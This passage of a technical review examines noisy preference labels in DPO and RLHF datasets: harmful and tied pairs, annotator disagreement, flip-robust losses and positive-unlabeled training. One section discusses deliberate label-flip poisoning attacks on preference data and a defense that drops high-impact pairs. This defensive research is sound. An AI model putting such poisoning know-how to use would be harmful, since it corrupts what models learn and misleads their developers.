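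The 43.7% also limits how many rejected responses can be harmless. Assume that the crowdworkers always preferred a harmless response to a harmful one, and that the two responses to a given prompt were independent, each with probability π of being harmless. The share of both-bad pairs, 43.7%, is then the average of (1 − π)² across prompts. If π is the same for every prompt, it is 34%, and only 11% of rejected responses are harmless. If some prompts always produce harmless responses and the others never do, 56% of rejected responses are harmless. Duan and colleagues found that chosen responses in this dataset were only marginally less harmful than rejected ones, which suggests the upper half of this range, since the two groups would differ greatly at the lower end.

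The harmful shares in the two audits, 43.7% and 6.6%, differ mostly because the first covers only the harmless part of the dataset, while the second covers both the helpful and harmless parts. The harmless part makes up about 27% of the dataset. If no chosen response in the helpful part were harmful, the share for the whole dataset would be 0.27 × 43.7%, or about 12%. The rest of the gap could come from the different judges and from the longer conversations, which offer more chances for harm and which the GPT-4o-mini audit left out.

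The choice of judge can matter a great deal. *SAFER* (2025) describes a search of all 161,000 pairs using Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. The search found a safe chosen response and a harmful rejected one in 1,300 pairs, or 0.8%, a tenth of the share that GPT-4o-mini found among single-turn pairs. Under either judge, a harmful response lost to a harmless one in very few pairs.

### Ties in ratings and votes

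UltraFeedback covers general requests, with prompts from six collections that include ShareGPT conversations, the FLAN set of language tasks and questions that test truthfulness. GPT-4 rated each response on criteria such as helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) combined these ratings into one quality score per response and found identical scores in 17.0% of all 383,000 possible pairs.

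In the version that Tunstall and colleagues prepared for training, 12.1% of pairs are ties. They paired the highest-scored of four responses with a random one of the other three, so two responses that both scored below the best are never paired. In each tie, therefore, the rejected response scored as high as the best of the four.

In one of these pairs, the question is what activity Ninette de Valois was professionally involved in. Both responses answer that it was ballet and that de Valois was a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 gave each 8.5 points. The response recorded as chosen adds only a statement of 95% confidence. The other response, also correct, became a negative example.

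The 17.0% includes pairs tied at any score, so in some of them both responses are poor. It also leaves out near-ties, such as responses scored 8.5 and 8.25, which may differ no more than the two answers about ballet.

On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users send their own prompts to two anonymous models, read both responses and vote. In an early release of these votes, Guo and colleagues counted 29.4% as ties.

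Newer releases separate "tie" votes from "both bad" votes. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analyzed 128,317 English-language comparisons from mid-2024 and from April to July 2025. Users voted "tie" in 17% of them and "both bad" in 15%. Together that is just under a third, close to the early release's one figure for all ties.

A "both bad" vote means the user found both responses bad by their own standard, whatever that was. An ordinary tie suggests that both were good, because the user could have voted "both bad" instead. In the other 69% of votes, the user picked a winner, but may still have thought both responses were good, or thought both were bad and picked the less bad one. The 17% and 15% are therefore better read as minimum shares of both-good and both-bad pairs than as estimates of the totals.

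### When a reward model prefers the rejected response

Most datasets have neither safety labels nor a tie option. A check that needs neither is to score both responses with a separate reward model and count how often the rejected one scores higher. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) does this for five open datasets that developers use for DPO. In four of them, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and the general-purpose collections TuluDPO and ORPO, the reward model scored the rejected response higher in 20–30% of pairs.

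Code-Preference-Pairs, a collection of programming answers, had fewer such reversals. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that missing features and syntax errors make the better program easier to recognize. But the collection also has pairs with a small difference in reward, particularly where the two programs are functionally identical and therefore either both correct or both incorrect.

A reversal can occur without a labeling error. When two responses are equally good, minor differences determine both the recorded label and the reward model's ranking, and the two may agree only half the time. Suppose that they always agree when there is a real difference and agree by chance otherwise. If t is the share of pairs without a real difference, agreement is 1 − t/2, so agreement of 70–80% would mean that 40–60% of pairs have no real difference. But the same agreement rate could also occur if every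 pair had a clear winner and either the label or the reward model were wrong in 20–30% of them. The agreement rate cannot distinguish these cases. Human annotators also often disagree with each other.

For the same reason, the 20–30% is not a flip rate. A flip rate counts only mixed pairs, but a reward model can also prefer a rejected response when both responses are correct, because the rejected one is clearer or more complete.

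### Harmless, correct or useful

In the Arena data, how often both responses are accurate or both inaccurate depends heavily on the cutoff. Fradkin and colleagues had the language model GLM 5.2 score all 256,634 responses for factual accuracy on a scale from 0 to 10, and had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample. With scores grouped into low, middle and high, the two models agreed on an estimated 81% of responses.

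The published distribution gives π for any cutoff. About 69% of responses scored 7 or more, 56% scored 9 or more, and 40% scored 10. The pair-type frequencies in the following table are calculated by assuming that the two responses are independent and that every prompt has the same π.

| Lowest acceptable accuracy score | π | Both-good | Mixed | Both-bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 69% | 48% | 43% | 10% |
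| 9 | 56% | 31% | 49% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 48% | 36% |

If the judge always picks the better response, the both-good column is also the share of rejected responses that are acceptable. This share falls from 48% to 16% on the same data as the cutoff rises from 7 to 10. The two responses in an Arena comparison come from different models, but this should matter little, because differences between the models' average scores explain only 9% of the variation in accuracy. Differences between prompts probably matter more, and would raise the both-good and both-bad shares above those in the table.

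Users chose "both bad" in 15% of comparisons, between the 10% calculated for a cutoff of 7 and the 19% calculated for a cutoff of 9. This is only a loose check on the calculation, because users can reject an accurate response for being badly written or vote for the better of two inaccurate ones.

Many developers would discard the ties and train only on votes with a winner, which removes some acceptable responses from the rejected set. Suppose that, at a cutoff of 7, every ordinary tie was between two good responses and no both-good pair was voted "both bad". Discarding the ties would then leave 31 both-good pairs among the 69 with a winner, so 45% of rejected responses would still be acceptable. If all the "both bad" votes had also been cast on pairs of accurate responses, about 23% would be.

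Requiring responses to be useful as well as harmless can change the answer even more. In the sample from the harmless part of Anthropic's data, 56.3% of chosen conversations were harmless. Chehbouni and colleagues divided these into two groups. In the first, 44.5% of the sample, the model did no harm because it produced nonsense, repeated the question or did not understand it. In the second, 11.8% of the sample, it refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. A developer who also wants competent responses would accept only the second group.

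The stricter standard also affects which response should have won. Crowdworkers in the harmless part compared only harm, so their instructions made a careful refusal and a string of punctuation equally good, and either could lose. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The rejected response declines to provide it, and the chosen one asks what the question is. Neither reveals the address, so both are good on harmlessness alone. If an acceptable response must also deal with the request, only the rejected one qualifies, and the label is reversed.

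Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building pairs to a known standard. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a language model whose developers generated responses with five open models and filtered them. For harmful prompts, they paired a safe chosen response with an unsafe rejected one, so every such pair is mixed, apart from filtering mistakes. For harmless prompts, they paired a safe chosen response with an unnecessary refusal, which they wanted to make less likely. Both responses in these pairs are good if judged only on harmlessness, but the pairs are mixed if judged on usefulness.

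## Annotator error and disagreement

Researchers call many kinds of doubtful preference label "noise". The word covers four different things, and they need different remedies:

- A slip is a label that the annotator would withdraw after a second look. Someone misclicks, skims a response or misses a false statement in it.
- A close call is a choice between responses so similar in quality that the same person might pick either one on another day.
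- A difference in taste is a stable disagreement between people. One annotator reliably prefers the short answer and another the long one.
- Deliberate corruption is a label that someone has reversed to change what the model learns.

Collecting repeat judgments helps separate slips, close calls and differences in taste. When the same annotator judges a pair again, most slips disappear, close calls can go either way, and tastes stay the same. Asking other people shows where tastes differ. Relabeling also exposes deliberate corruption, but a spot check can easily miss it if an attacker has reversed only a few pairs.

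Some labels don't reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, take this idea from survey research, where people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave almost random answers. They also describe annotators who interpret the instructions differently, such as one who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may be consistent, so asking them again would not reveal the problem. In experiments on two datasets of human feedback, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

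### How often annotators agree

For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared the same 120 pairs of answers. The researchers left out one person who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. For the remaining five, Krippendorff's α was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. In 63% of disagreements between two people, one had picked a winner and the other had called a tie. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's κ (a similar measure for two people) of 0.68.

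AI judges also agree less often when ties count as verdicts. In *MindTailor* (2026), pairs of AI judges gave the same verdict 66–76% of the time with ties counted, and 82–91% of the time when neither judge called a tie. The paper cites human figures from 2023 of 63% and 81%. A dataset with no tie option records all these ties as wins and losses.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The questions came from their own chat histories, so unfamiliarity with the subject probably doesn't explain the inconsistency.

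In a simple model, a person departs from their usual choice with probability ε each time, independently. Their two choices then match with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so a match rate of 68% gives ε = 0.2. For slight preferences, ε is about 0.29. The real rates of reversal may be lower, because a switch to "about the same" also counted as a mismatch. The estimates are also uncertain because the sample had only 75 comparisons.

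Agreement depends on the subject and on how different the responses are. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), AI judges agreed 78% of the time overall, and they agreed least when the two responses came from closely related models of different sizes. *TaP* (2025) reports almost 80% agreement between people on 300 prompts, compared with 60–75% in earlier work. It also reports more than 90% agreement between AI annotators. High agreement among AI annotators may partly reflect shared habits, so it is weak evidence that their labels are right.

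Very high agreement figures usually come from filtered data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a κ of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs, each judged by three to five people. They kept the three judgments that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. They also dropped every pair in which at least one annotator had called both responses invalid, which removed some pairs in which both responses were bad. For the earlier dataset *HelpSteer2* (2024), reviews and automated checks raised the κ for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706.

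As with the reward-model check, an agreement rate does not determine how many labels are wrong. Agreement of 81% could mean that two annotators each mislabel 11% of pairs, or that they choose at random on 38% of pairs. Correcting for flipped labels could help only in the first case.

### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two datasets to find out which kind of noise is most common. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. They used a version of HelpSteer2 that included the pairs its developers had dropped for high disagreement.

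Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better than the other.

The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the causes. The following table shows the share of disputed pairs with each of the most common causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

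| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

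Most of these are differences in taste. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response gives 356 words of advice, and the other gives 53 words that mostly amount to "it depends". Either would satisfy many people, but whichever loses becomes a negative example. Annotator mistakes probably account for part of the last row, since an error in a response is easy to overlook. Some of the refusal disputes may be about whether a response is acceptable, because annotators can disagree about whether a model should have answered.

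Reward models lose this information. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an openly available reward model, on MultiPref. On pairs where no annotator opposed the majority, the model gave the higher-scored response an average 84% chance of winning. On pairs that most annotators had called ties, the average was still 76%. The reward models they trained themselves were about as decisive on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, even when the training data included every annotator's vote.

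### Correcting for a known flip rate

Slips are the noise best suited to a mathematical correction. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that every pair has a true order and that the recorded label reverses it with the same known probability ε, below one half. They change the DPO loss so that the effect of the reversals cancels on average.

Write L(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss at margin m. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the margin, so the loss for the reverse order is L(−m). The corrected loss C has to average to the clean loss whichever order is true:

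(1 − ε) · C(m) + ε · C(−m) = L(m)

(1 − ε) · C(−m) + ε · C(m) = L(−m)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, and then subtracting, removes C(−m). The factor left on C(m) is (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε. So:

C(m) = ((1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)) / (1 − 2ε)

The robust DPO loss corrects for labels that are reversed with probability ε. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a pair's true order has a margin of 1. The clean loss is L(1) = 0.313 for the true order and L(−1) = 1.313 for the reverse. If the label records the true order, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.02. If the label is reversed, it is (0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313) / 0.6 = 1.65. Since 80% of labels are right, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, which equals the clean loss for the true order.

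However, no single label gets the value 0.31. The correction works only across many labels, and the extra variation increases the amount of data needed. In Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO would with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as much at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as much at ε = 0.4.

One test of robust DPO used movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true preferences. Pairs with nearly equal scores were discarded, so every remaining pair had a clear true order, and 40% of the labels were then reversed. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO on the noisy labels had 0.88. A second test used Anthropic's dialogues, where the true flip rate is unknown, and set the assumed rate, ε, to 0.1. Robust DPO improved a Llama 2 model's win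 rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO.

Setting ε too high can erase a real minority preference. Suppose nobody slips, but 80% of annotators prefer one response and 20% the other. With enough labels on that pair, ordinary DPO would settle at a margin of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which predicts an 80% win rate. A developer who mistakes the 20% for slips and sets ε = 0.2 gets a corrected win rate of (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4) = 100%, which makes the best margin infinite.

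### Why label smoothing is a different method

In 2023 Eric Mitchell proposed another loss for noisy labels, conservative DPO or cDPO. It mixes the two orders instead of subtracting one from the other:

L_cDPO(m) = (1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m)

This is label smoothing, which replaces a certain label with a softer one, such as 80% for the recorded winner and 20% for the loser. The formula resembles the robust one apart from a sign and a divisor, but the effect on training is the opposite. Because L(−m) = L(m) + m, both losses reduce to the DPO loss plus a term in the margin:

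robust DPO: L(m) − m · ε / (1 − 2ε)

cDPO: L(m) + m · ε

Compared with DPO, robust DPO adds a reward for a larger margin, and cDPO adds a penalty. The table below compares the losses for the same pair, with a margin of 1 and ε = 0.2.

| Loss | Label in the true order | Label reversed | Average over labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.51 |
| Robust DPO | −0.02 | 1.65 | 0.31 |
| cDPO | 0.51 | 1.11 | 0.63 |

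Only robust DPO recovers the clean loss of 0.31. The methods also differ in how hard they push the two responses apart. DPO's weight on a pair, σ(−m), is 0.27 at this margin. Robust DPO adds ε / (1 − 2ε), which gives 0.60, and cDPO subtracts ε, which gives 0.07. For a single pair, cDPO stops pushing at a margin of 1.39, while robust DPO's weight never falls below 0.33.

Papers sometimes conflate cDPO, which smooths the labels, with robust DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) surveys robust losses, including robust DPO, and says the technique is also known as label smoothing, though its later comparison of gradients correctly separates the methods. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes cDPO as softening the labels and robust DPO as removing the bias. The distinction matters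 for acceptable responses that lost, because on a pair with one label, cDPO limits how far training separates the responses, while robust DPO separates them faster than DPO does.

### Flip rates that differ between pairs and annotators

A single flip rate is unrealistic, because annotators make more mistakes on long or confusing responses. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate rate for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), predicts the rate from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the model finds their text, and their implicit rewards. If p is the model's probability that the recorded winner is truly better, the probability of seeing the recorded label is:

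(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

Training maximizes this quantity, alternating between estimating the flip rates and updating the language model. A pair has no effect when its estimated flip rate is one half, and when the rate is higher, training pushes in the opposite direction from the label. Xu and colleagues prove that, with the correct flip rates, the best model is the same as with clean data.

To test FA-DPO, researchers reversed 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback and trained a model with 1 billion parameters. Trained with FA-DPO, the model ranked 71% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 52% with DPO and 48% with robust DPO. The reversals depended on features such as length. This suited FA-DPO, which looks for such patterns, and violated robust DPO's assumption that all pairs are equally likely to be reversed. With no added reversals, the model ranked 73% of pairs correctly with FA-DPO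 and 68% with DPO, but the win rates of its responses were nearly the same, at 66.9% and 67.0%.

Votes alone are not enough to distinguish flips from close calls. Suppose that 62% of a very large number of labels favor one response. The true preference could be 62% with no flips, 70% with a flip rate of 0.2, or 100% with a flip rate of 0.38. FA-DPO resolves this ambiguity by assuming that flips depend on its features in a particular way. If people disagree more about long responses, the method could count their disagreement as error.

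Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the reliability of annotators and of individual labels together. The method, robust enhanced policy optimization, gives annotator k a reliability η, the probability that their label matches the true order. The probability that one particular label is correct is then:

w = p · η / (p · η + (1 − p) · (1 − η))

Suppose an annotator has a reliability of 0.8. If the model gives the recorded winner a 73% chance of being truly better, w is 0.92, and training mostly follows the label. If that chance is only 5%, w is 0.17, and training mostly follows the reverse order. Each annotator's reliability then becomes the average w of their labels, and the cycle repeats.

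Cao and colleagues added this procedure to four training methods, including DPO, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The largest gain in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, was 7.0 percentage points. They also prove that the procedure recovers the annotators' true reliabilities if the model already predicts the true preferences perfectly.

The method's central assumption, stated explicitly, is that each pair has a noise-free preference, the label that annotators would give if they made no errors. This assumption fits accidental errors but poorly fits differences in taste. An annotator who consistently likes short answers, in a group that likes long ones, would get a low reliability score. The method could then reverse that person's labels, even though they contain no mistakes.

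### How much noise training can absorb

Randomly flipped preference labels can do little harm when the data are plentiful and the distinction is clear. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied how often a model trained on noisy labels ranks new pairs incorrectly. In their mathematical model, the examples form two clusters, each with its own correct answer. If the clusters are compact and far apart, the error rate stays near zero until the flip rate is close to one half, and at exactly one half the trained model does no better than chance.

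Flipping labels at random with probability ε below one half weakens the majority in each cluster but does not reverse it. When the clusters are harder to tell apart, the model needs more data, and the amount grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for robust DPO. The result applies to mislabeled pairs and, with small adjustments, to pairs whose labels are uncertain because the two responses have similar rewards.

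To test the theory, Im and Li reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in datasets of statements about AI behavior and trained Llama models on them. Accuracy fell at lower flip rates for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions than for statements about willingness to make acausal trades, which the models' internal representations separated better. In both the theory and these tests, every example has one right answer, so neither covers a pair of equally good responses.

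Deliberate corruption is harder to withstand because an attacker can choose the most damaging pairs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes this for log-linear models, a simplified class in which the trainable weights act on fixed features of each response. If v is the difference between the two responses' features, the gradient is −β · σ(−m) · v for the original label and β · σ(m) · v for the reversed label. Because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, a flip shifts the gradient by β · v, regardless of the model's current weights.

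A defender can therefore compute the possible damage from each pair before training, without knowing which labels are false. Reversing the label on two nearly identical responses does little damage because their features are almost the same. Yang and colleagues propose removing the K pairs that could do the most damage, where K is the greatest number of flipped labels the defender expects. A softer version gives those pairs less weight.

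Their main theorem limits how far training on the attacked data can depart from training on the full clean data. The bound has one part for the flips that survive and another for the bias from removing honest pairs. In their experiments, removal helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-impact pairs. The defense does not identify false labels, and it may discard many clear comparisons in which the responses differ a lot.

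### What a flip correction leaves in place

All the flip corrections above assume that one response is truly better and are designed to recover that order. They can repair a mixed pair whose label was reversed. For example, if an annotator accidentally chose the advice to mix bleach with ammonia, a successful correction would restore the warning as the winner.

In a both-good pair, the recorded order may already be correct. Suppose that every annotator prefers "Canberra" with a sentence of history to "Canberra" alone. No label needs to be flipped, yet the rejected answer is still correct. With ε = 0, robust DPO is identical to DPO, so it penalizes the short answer just as much.

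In the earlier calculation with π = 0.7 and ε = 0.2, 57% of rejected responses were acceptable. Correcting every annotator error would lower that share only to 49%. For a stronger model with π = 0.95, it would fall from 92% to 90%.

Annotators can also agree on which response is better but disagree about whether the loser is acceptable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives the example of two annotators who both rate the winner "good", while one rates the loser "normal" and the other rates it "bad". Both judgments produce the same preference pair, so the disagreement doesn't appear in the data a flip model uses.

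Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, measured acceptability directly. They had 20 Malaysian participants mark three responses to each of 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it formed Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

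In the counts published by Chua and colleagues, a majority accepted 232 of the 321 responses, including at least one for every prompt but one. If the most accepted response to each prompt were the winner, 126 of the 214 losers (59%) would still be acceptable to a majority. The share may differ for ordinary requests, because the prompts concerned contested topics and the researchers sought responses with different stances. The researchers conclude that a ranking with a single winner cannot distinguish a valid loser from an invalid one.

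Flip models also treat errors in both directions alike. Good responses among the rejected ones are closer to one-sided noise, and positive-unlabeled methods such as PU-DPO start from that assumption.

### One label per pair

Repeated labels would reduce the problem for close calls. Suppose that many annotators judge the same pair and a share q of them prefers response A. The average DPO loss, with m as the margin in favor of A, is:

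−q · log σ(m) − (1 − q) · log σ(−m)

Its lowest point is where σ(m) = q, so the best margin is:

m* = log(q / (1 − q))

Qu and colleagues derive this result in their analysis of noisy labels. The best margin is 4.60 at q = 99%, 0.20 at 55%, and zero at 50%. Training on an evenly matched pair with balanced labels therefore does not push the model toward either response.

When equal numbers of labels favor A and B, the gradient returns the margin to zero, where the labels cancel. If the margin has drifted to 1, each label for A pushes it up with a weight of 0.27, and each label for B pushes it down with a weight of 0.73, so the net push is downward.

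Most datasets have only one label per pair. The observed share is then 100% for one response, and the best margin is infinite, even if half of all annotators would have chosen the other response. When annotators are evenly split like this, chance decides which response training favors. The push to widen the margin shrinks to 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at 5, but it never reaches zero or changes direction. With β = 0.1, every increase of 1 in the margin multiplies the ratio between the two responses' probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

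Other pairs can offset some of this. If long answers win half of the close comparisons in a dataset and short answers win the other half, training on them shouldn't make the model prefer longer answers in general. But a large model can also memorize the outcomes of individual pairs, which keeps lowering the loss. In practice, developers stop training after a limited number of steps, which keeps the margins finite but doesn't make them match the strength of the preferences.

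Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, wanted strong preferences to have larger margins than weak ones, but ordinary labels do not record strength. They used extra labels showing which of two preferences was stronger, and required the stronger one's margin to be at least as large as the weaker one's. The margins had no upper limit, and the loss could explode during training until the researchers capped the target margin.

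Corrections for flipped labels do not solve the problem either. When a pair has only one label, robust DPO keeps widening the margin between the two responses indefinitely. cDPO stops at a set margin, but uses the same one for every pair, whether the responses are two correct names for a capital or a safe and a dangerous piece of advice. FA-DPO can ignore an evenly matched pair if its features let it recognize one.

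Collecting a few labels per pair helps, but annotators can still agree by chance. If four people independently judge an evenly matched pair, they all pick the same response one time in eight. With three people, it happens one time in four. Training on these unanimous labels still keeps widening the margin between the two responses. Taking the majority vote loses most of the benefit of extra labels, because it records a two-to-one vote the same way as a unanimous one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead turns several annotations into soft labels that preserve the vote shares, using MultiPref and three other datasets.

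Vote shares still measure which answer annotators prefer, not whether each answer is acceptable. If 95% of annotators prefer the Canberra answer with the sentence of history, the best margin is 2.94, so training makes the shorter correct answer less likely relative to the longer one.

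## Treating rejected responses as unlabeled instead of bad

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning uses one set of examples known to be positive and a second, unlabeled set that may contain both positives and negatives. Medical records fit this setup because a listed disease is good evidence that the patient has it, but a disease's absence from the record is weak evidence that the patient doesn't. Similarly, a developer could treat chosen responses as positive examples and rejected responses as unlabeled ones.

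Researchers used PU learning to train reward models before DPO existed. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) treats experiences with known rewards as positive examples and the agent's own experience as unlabeled. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the same idea to recorded attempts at a task, which are an unknown mixture of successes and failures.

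### Deriving the loss without bad examples

Suppose a classifier has to separate good responses from bad ones. Write ℓ₊ for the loss on a response if its label is "good" and ℓ₋ for the loss if its label is "bad". If a share π of responses is good, the average loss with correct labels is:

R = π · avg_good(ℓ₊) + (1 − π) · avg_bad(ℓ₋)

The second term requires examples of bad responses, which PU data do not contain. But the unlabeled responses are a mixture, with a share π of good ones and a share 1 − π of bad ones. Labeling them all "bad" therefore gives an average loss of:

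avg_unlabeled(ℓ₋) = π · avg_good(ℓ₋) + (1 − π) · avg_bad(ℓ₋)

The first term on the right is the loss from calling good responses bad. The known good responses are enough to estimate it. Subtracting it from both sides leaves the loss on the truly bad responses:

(1 − π) · avg_bad(ℓ₋) = avg_unlabeled(ℓ₋) − π · avg_good(ℓ₋)

Putting this into the first formula gives a loss that needs only good and unlabeled examples:

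R = π · avg_good(ℓ₊) + avg_unlabeled(ℓ₋) − π · avg_good(ℓ₋)

Feng and colleagues trace this formula to work by Marthinus du Plessis and others in 2014 and 2015.

The same subtraction works for any countable trait, such as length. Suppose π = 0.7, and 60% of good responses and 20% of bad ones are long. Then 48% of the unlabeled responses are long (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%). A developer who knows only the 48%, the 60% and π can recover the share of bad responses that are long as (48% − 0.7 × 60%) / 0.3 = 20%.

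### Random labeling and the value of π

The subtraction is right only if the known good responses resemble the good ones hidden in the unlabeled set. The usual assumption, called selected completely at random (SCAR), is that every good response was equally likely to be labeled, whatever its other features. If labelers had favored long answers, so that 66% of the known good responses were long instead of 60%, the formula would put the share of long bad responses at 6%.

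The formula's estimate also depends heavily on π. In the length example, the estimate for bad responses is 30% if π = 0.6 and 0% if π = 0.8. At π = 0.85 it is −20%, which is impossible, so the data rule out that value.

Some methods estimate π by finding the largest value consistent with the data. If 48% of unlabeled responses and 60% of good ones are long, π can be at most 48/60 = 0.8, since otherwise the unlabeled set would contain more long responses than it does. The true value is 0.7, so length gives a loose limit. A trait that only good responses have would give the exact value. Best-Bin Estimation, a method from 2021, trains a classifier to find the group of examples that comes closest to containing only good responses.

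Another approach, which Charles Elkan and Keith Noto introduced in 2008, trains a classifier to tell known good examples from unlabeled ones. Its average score on the unlabeled examples, divided by its average score on known good examples that it has not seen, estimates π. If the averages are 0.41 and 0.59, π is about 0.7. Because the unlabeled set is a mixture, this ratio equals:

π + (1 − π) · (average score of bad examples / average score of good examples)

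The estimate of π is exact only if bad examples score zero. If the classifier cannot separate good examples from bad ones at all, the estimate is 1, whatever the true value of π.

Researchers also sometimes choose the share of successes instead of estimating it. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, for example, sets it to 0.5 throughout.

### Why the loss needs a floor at zero

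The difference avg_unlabeled(ℓ₋) − π · avg_good(ℓ₋) estimates a loss on bad responses. The true loss cannot be negative, but the estimate can be when the number of examples is limited and the model is flexible.

The usual logistic losses for a score s are ℓ₊ = log(1 + e^(−s)) and ℓ₋ = log(1 + e^s). A large model can memorize which responses have labels and give every known good response a score of 5 and every unlabeled response a score of −5. With π = 0.7, the difference is then 0.007 − 0.7 × 5.007, or about −3.5. Scores of 10 and −10 bring it down to −7, and scores further from zero lower it without limit. The model keeps improving by this measure, but it has learned only which responses have labels, and it classifies every good response among the unlabeled ones as bad.

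In 2017 Ryuichi Kiryo and colleagues proposed replacing the difference with zero whenever it falls below zero:

R = π · avg_good(ℓ₊) + max(0, avg_unlabeled(ℓ₋) − π · avg_good(ℓ₋))

The memorizing model then gains almost nothing from more extreme scores. But the estimate is no longer exactly right on average, because the floor removes errors in only one direction.

Feng and colleagues tested two corrections of this kind on image comparisons. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a deep network trained without a correction classified 58% of test images correctly when π was 0.2. Setting negative parts of the loss to zero raised this to 81%, and using their absolute value raised it to 83%. The corrections made little difference with simple linear models, which cannot memorize much.

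### Chosen responses are a mixture too

PU learning requires a clean set of good examples, and chosen responses are not clean, because the winner of a both-bad pair is bad as well. Preference pairs are therefore better described as two unlabeled sets with different acceptable shares. Let a be the acceptable share of the chosen responses and b that of the rejected ones. The trait frequencies of good and bad responses follow from two equations with two unknowns, and the solution for bad responses is:

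bad = (a · rejected − b · chosen) / (a − b)

This works whenever a and b differ. PU learning is the special case a = 1. Chiang and Sugiyama's framework covers fifteen kinds of incomplete labeling, including learning from two unlabeled sets, and they show how to rewrite the loss for each.

Feng and colleagues derived a version for comparisons. Under their data model, which counts mixed pairs once, b/a is exactly π, so the formula simplifies to (rejected − π · chosen) / (1 − π). The matching loss is:

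R = avg_chosen(ℓ₊ − π · ℓ₋) + avg_rejected(ℓ₋ − (1 − π) · ℓ₊)

Without the subtracted terms, this would be ordinary training with winners labeled good and losers labeled bad. The subtracted terms remove the expected effect of bad winners and good losers.

In the length example, at π = 0.7 under this data model, 89% of chosen responses and 62% of rejected ones are acceptable, so 55.4% of chosen responses and 44.8% of rejected ones are long. The correction gives (44.8% − 0.7 × 55.4%) / 0.3 = 20%, which is the true share of bad responses that are long. Treating all rejected responses as bad would give 44.8%, more than twice the true share. Ordinary PU learning, which assumes every chosen response is good, would give 27%.

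The weights change if the dataset keeps every mixed pair, as preference datasets usually do. The acceptable shares are then 91% and 49%, and the general formula becomes:

bad = ((2 − π) · rejected − π · chosen) / (2(1 − π))

| With π = 0.7 | Mixed pairs counted once | Mixed pairs counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses that are long | 55.4% | 56.4% |
| Rejected responses that are long | 44.8% | 39.6% |
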